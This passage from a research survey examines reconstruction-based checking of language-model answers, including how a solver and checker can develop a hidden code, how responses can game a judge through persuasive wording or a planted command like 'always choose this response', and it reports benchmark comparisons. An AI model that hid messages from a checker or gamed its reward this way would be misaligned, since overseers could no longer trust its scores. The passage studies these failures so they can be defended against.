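*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap in an earlier system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at sorting the same states into categories. A wrong solution to a word problem can likewise identify its question.

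The most direct remedy is to remove the hidden channel. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) added a filter to CycleGAN that removes fine detail before the second network receives the image. On microscope images of cell nuclei, the filtered system produced better training data for a program that outlines the nuclei. For text, a developer could have a different model paraphrase each response before the checker reads it. That would disrupt a code based on word choice, but it would leave a plain restatement of the question or an unrounded number intact. Using a checker that never trained with the solver also helps, because the two have had no opportunity to develop a code.

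### What a fixed comparison protects against

Persuasive wording can earn a high score from a judge, but a backward check has a fixed target. If the hidden number is 69, code will reject 75 however confident the solution sounds. This rules out the always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues observed, at least in its simple form, because the checker never gives a verdict. A command such as "always choose this response" also has no judge to influence.

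The protection is weaker if a language model makes the comparison, as in RCoT, or decides whether a different book title would also fit, as in ProCo. It is also incomplete if the checker reads the full response, because the response can influence what the checker writes. A response written to game the check could include the wording of the question instead of a request for a high score.

Comparing the reconstruction with the original question does not protect against a model that remembers the question, a misconception shared by the forward and backward steps, or an answer that keeps too much information from the question. In all three cases the recovered text matches the original, so a stricter comparison would not help.

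An and colleagues compared their reconstruction reward with scores from a language model that judged search agents against written criteria. Agents trained on reconstruction did better on average across the seven question sets at all three model sizes.

| Agent | Reward from reconstruction | Reward from a judge | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60.6% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
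| Qwen3, 4B | 63.6% | 57.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 66.2% | 62.4% | 64.9% |

The advantage is less clear for the largest agent because it comes almost entirely from TriviaQA. On that set, the agent trained on reconstruction scored 89.6% and the one trained with the judge scored 55.6%. On the other six sets, the agent trained with the judge scored an average of 1.3 points higher. The experiment also measured accuracy after ordinary training, not resistance to deliberate manipulation, so it doesn't show that training with the judge gave worse results because agents had learned to game it.

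Adding a judge to reconstruction might catch a wrong calculation in a response that matches its question perfectly, but it can also lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues combined FLIP with three kinds of direct judgement in a majority vote, average accuracy with small models fell from 34.5% to 20.4%. Part of the drop may come from ties, which counted as errors, but the judges were also less accurate than FLIP and could outvote it. Wang and colleagues suggest using each method for the errors it detects best, or weighting the votes by confidence.
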